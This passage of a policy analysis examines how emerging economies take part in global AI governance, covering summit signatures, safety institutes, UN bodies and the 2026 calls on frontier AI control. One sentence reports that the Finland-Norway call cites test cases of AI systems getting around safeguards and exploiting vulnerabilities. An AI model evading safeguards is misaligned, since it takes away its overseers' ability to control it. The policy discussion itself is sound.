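More plausibly, emerging economies take part in the talks but steer them towards access, skills and computing power. The changes in the summits' titles and texts fit this view. So does the Kigali programme, where governance was one of seven subjects, alongside infrastructure, data and entrepreneurship, and so does WAICO, whose founders include Ethiopia, Senegal, South Africa and Zambia.

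Emerging economies probably welcomed the global summits' shift away from catastrophic risk more than they caused it. The Paris summit, hosted by France, dropped the subject from its statement, and the rich members of the network of AI safety institutes changed the network's name themselves. Emerging economies had also just signed the most detailed text on severe risks, in Seoul. Drafts of the Paris statement with each delegation's comments would be better evidence of who caused the shift than the final version is.

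### Whether invitations, money and staff decide

Participation most closely matches who was invited. Eight of the 16 countries were among the 30 that Britain invited in 2023: Indonesia, the Philippines, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Brazil, Chile and Mexico. These eight account for 28 of a possible 32 signatures, compared with 6 of 32 for the other eight. Every country that signed the Seoul ministers' statement came from the list of 30, and the expert panel draws its national members from the same list. Britain's choice of invitees therefore shaped who took part in several later processes.

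Even at the Paris and New Delhi summits, which were open to many more countries, the eight governments invited to Bletchley signed 14 times out of 16 and the others 6 times out of 16. The invited governments may have gained contacts and habits at Bletchley that led them to sign. Britain may equally have invited governments that were already active and would have signed anyway.

Money only partly explains which governments sign. Rwanda is far poorer than Malaysia or South Africa and signed all four texts. Governments could join the New Delhi declaration from home, so cost can't be why Nigeria and South Africa left it unsigned after signing in Paris. Staff shortages matter more for technical work, as Kenya's place in the network shows, because a paper on how to test AI agents has to be written by people who have tested them.

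### Smaller groups since September 2026

Much of the diplomacy on frontier risk has moved from large summits to smaller groups. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway published a call to keep the most advanced AI under human control. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) starts from recent cases of AI systems getting around safeguards in tests and exploiting vulnerabilities. Twenty countries backed the call at launch (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026), and 21 backed it a day later (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).

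The signers want more openness from companies, safety tests before release, independent evaluations, and a study of whether to create an international supervisory mechanism. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reports that South Africa signed, while the United States, China, Britain, France, India and Japan did not. South Africa had no place at Bletchley or on the expert panel, yet it backed stronger measures than any in the summit texts. This is the clearest case of a government's conduct abroad matching Iluobe and Selvan's "governance advocate" label. South Africa had also signed WAICO's founding agreement two months earlier, so a government can be concerned about control and also interested in access.

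The Paris Call for AI safety and security followed on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists its first signatories as six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, and four civil society groups. They committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, covering misuse for weapons, misalignment and loss of control. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the call was too weak.

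None of the six signers came from the three regions. Six is too few to infer much about any one region, and the call is still open to new signers. The text also gives emerging economies a reason to wait, because the signers plan to publish non-sensitive test results in a shared public repository. Malaysia or Kenya could use those results without signing, but they would have no say in which tests to run.

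The Paris Call opens by describing AI as an unprecedented driver of economic, scientific and social progress, and its signers say their work lays the foundations for "safe adoption". So rich governments also frame AI as an opportunity, in the same text where they address loss of control. Opportunity framing alone therefore can't explain why other texts leave out loss of control.

Even fewer governments make binding commitments. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy is the first binding international treaty on AI, and countries outside Europe may sign it. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped negotiate it. Okolo and Raji report that 16 countries had signed by July 2025, none of them from the Global Majority, their term for Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and most of Asia and Oceania. Eight non-European countries signed the Council's older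 data protection convention, so the Council being European does not necessarily deter countries elsewhere. Many states take years to sign a treaty that requires them to change their laws.

### Who is left out

A speaker quoted in a United Nations meeting transcript said that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, are not meaningfully engaged in the main international discussions of AI governance. The 2024 final report of the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI gave the same number for countries that belonged to none of seven initiatives, including Bletchley and Seoul. About 118 countries also attended the New Delhi summit, but this is a coincidence.

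If the UN figure is still the 2024 count, it is out of date. It implies that 75 of the UN's 193 members belonged to at least one of the seven initiatives and 118 belonged to none. Since 90 countries signed in New Delhi, at least 15 of them must have come from those 118, though signing a voluntary declaration may not count as meaningful engagement.

Technical bodies are harder to enter. Iluobe and Selvan point out that only one African country belongs to the network of AI safety institutes, and the network has no Latin American member. The UN process is meant to be more open. In Paris in 2025, the signers reaffirmed their commitment to a UN scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and the General Assembly set up both that August. Any member state can join the Dialogue without an invitation from a host country. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and do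 not represent their governments.

### Development demands and safety

There is a good case for including access in these talks. The speaker in the UN transcript noted that 5G networks cover 70% of people in Asia and the Pacific but 12% in Africa, and that Africa received 3% of the world's data centre investment in 2024. Rules that assume plentiful computing power would be useless to a regulator who has none. Access also matters for safety, because nobody can test a model without computers and trained staff. The demand dates back to the first summit, at Bletchley, where governments welcomed policies to help developing countries build this capacity.

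Okolo and Raji also argue, on grounds of fairness, that governments should help write agreements from the start, rather than join on the sidelines or sign what others have drafted. New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* likewise praises the effort to include these countries' perspectives at the summit and expresses hope that they will help design global AI rules.

The case against is that each meeting has limited time and the same few officials often handle every subject. The best evidence for it is that a promise made in Seoul lapsed. Ministers there planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe, and hoped to develop proposals before the Paris summit, but the Paris statement doesn't mention thresholds. HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reports that the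 United States and Britain both refused to sign the statement. The British government explained that the text did not deal adequately with national security.

The crowding-out argument is weaker than the lapsed promise suggests, because the Seoul ministers covered both subjects in one text. It had separate headings for safety, innovation and inclusivity, and the detailed passage on weapons and loss of control did not displace the one on helping developing countries. The two subjects compete more for officials' time than for space in the text. Hosts and powerful delegations chose to leave severe risks out of the later texts, and governments that wanted access to computing power did not need that omission.

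### Who speaks for each country

Officials mostly represent these countries at the summits. The Philippines, for example, sent its information technology secretary, Ivan John Uy, to the ministers' meeting in Seoul. The expert panel is more mixed, and its members from the three regions include ministry staff, academics and a company director nominated by Mexico. Rich countries nominate business people too. Japan, for example, nominated Hiroaki Kitano, Sony's chief technology officer.

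The UN's earlier advisory body had 39 members, listed in the United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*. Those working in Brazil, Egypt, Kenya, Mexico, Senegal, Singapore and South Africa were officials, academics or lawyers. The members from technology companies worked at Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Sony and the start-up Collinear AI, and Google's James Manyika co-chaired the body. Business therefore took part at the UN mainly through large foreign firms, and did not need a national council in countries such as Kenya or Brazil to do so.

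Companies signed the Paris Call alongside heads of government. One was Microsoft, whose head of government affairs for Africa sits on the Africa AI Council. Microsoft has endorsed a text on misalignment and loss of control that none of the seven governments on that council had signed at its launch. If the council never discusses those risks, its members can't say it is because Microsoft refuses to acknowledge them.
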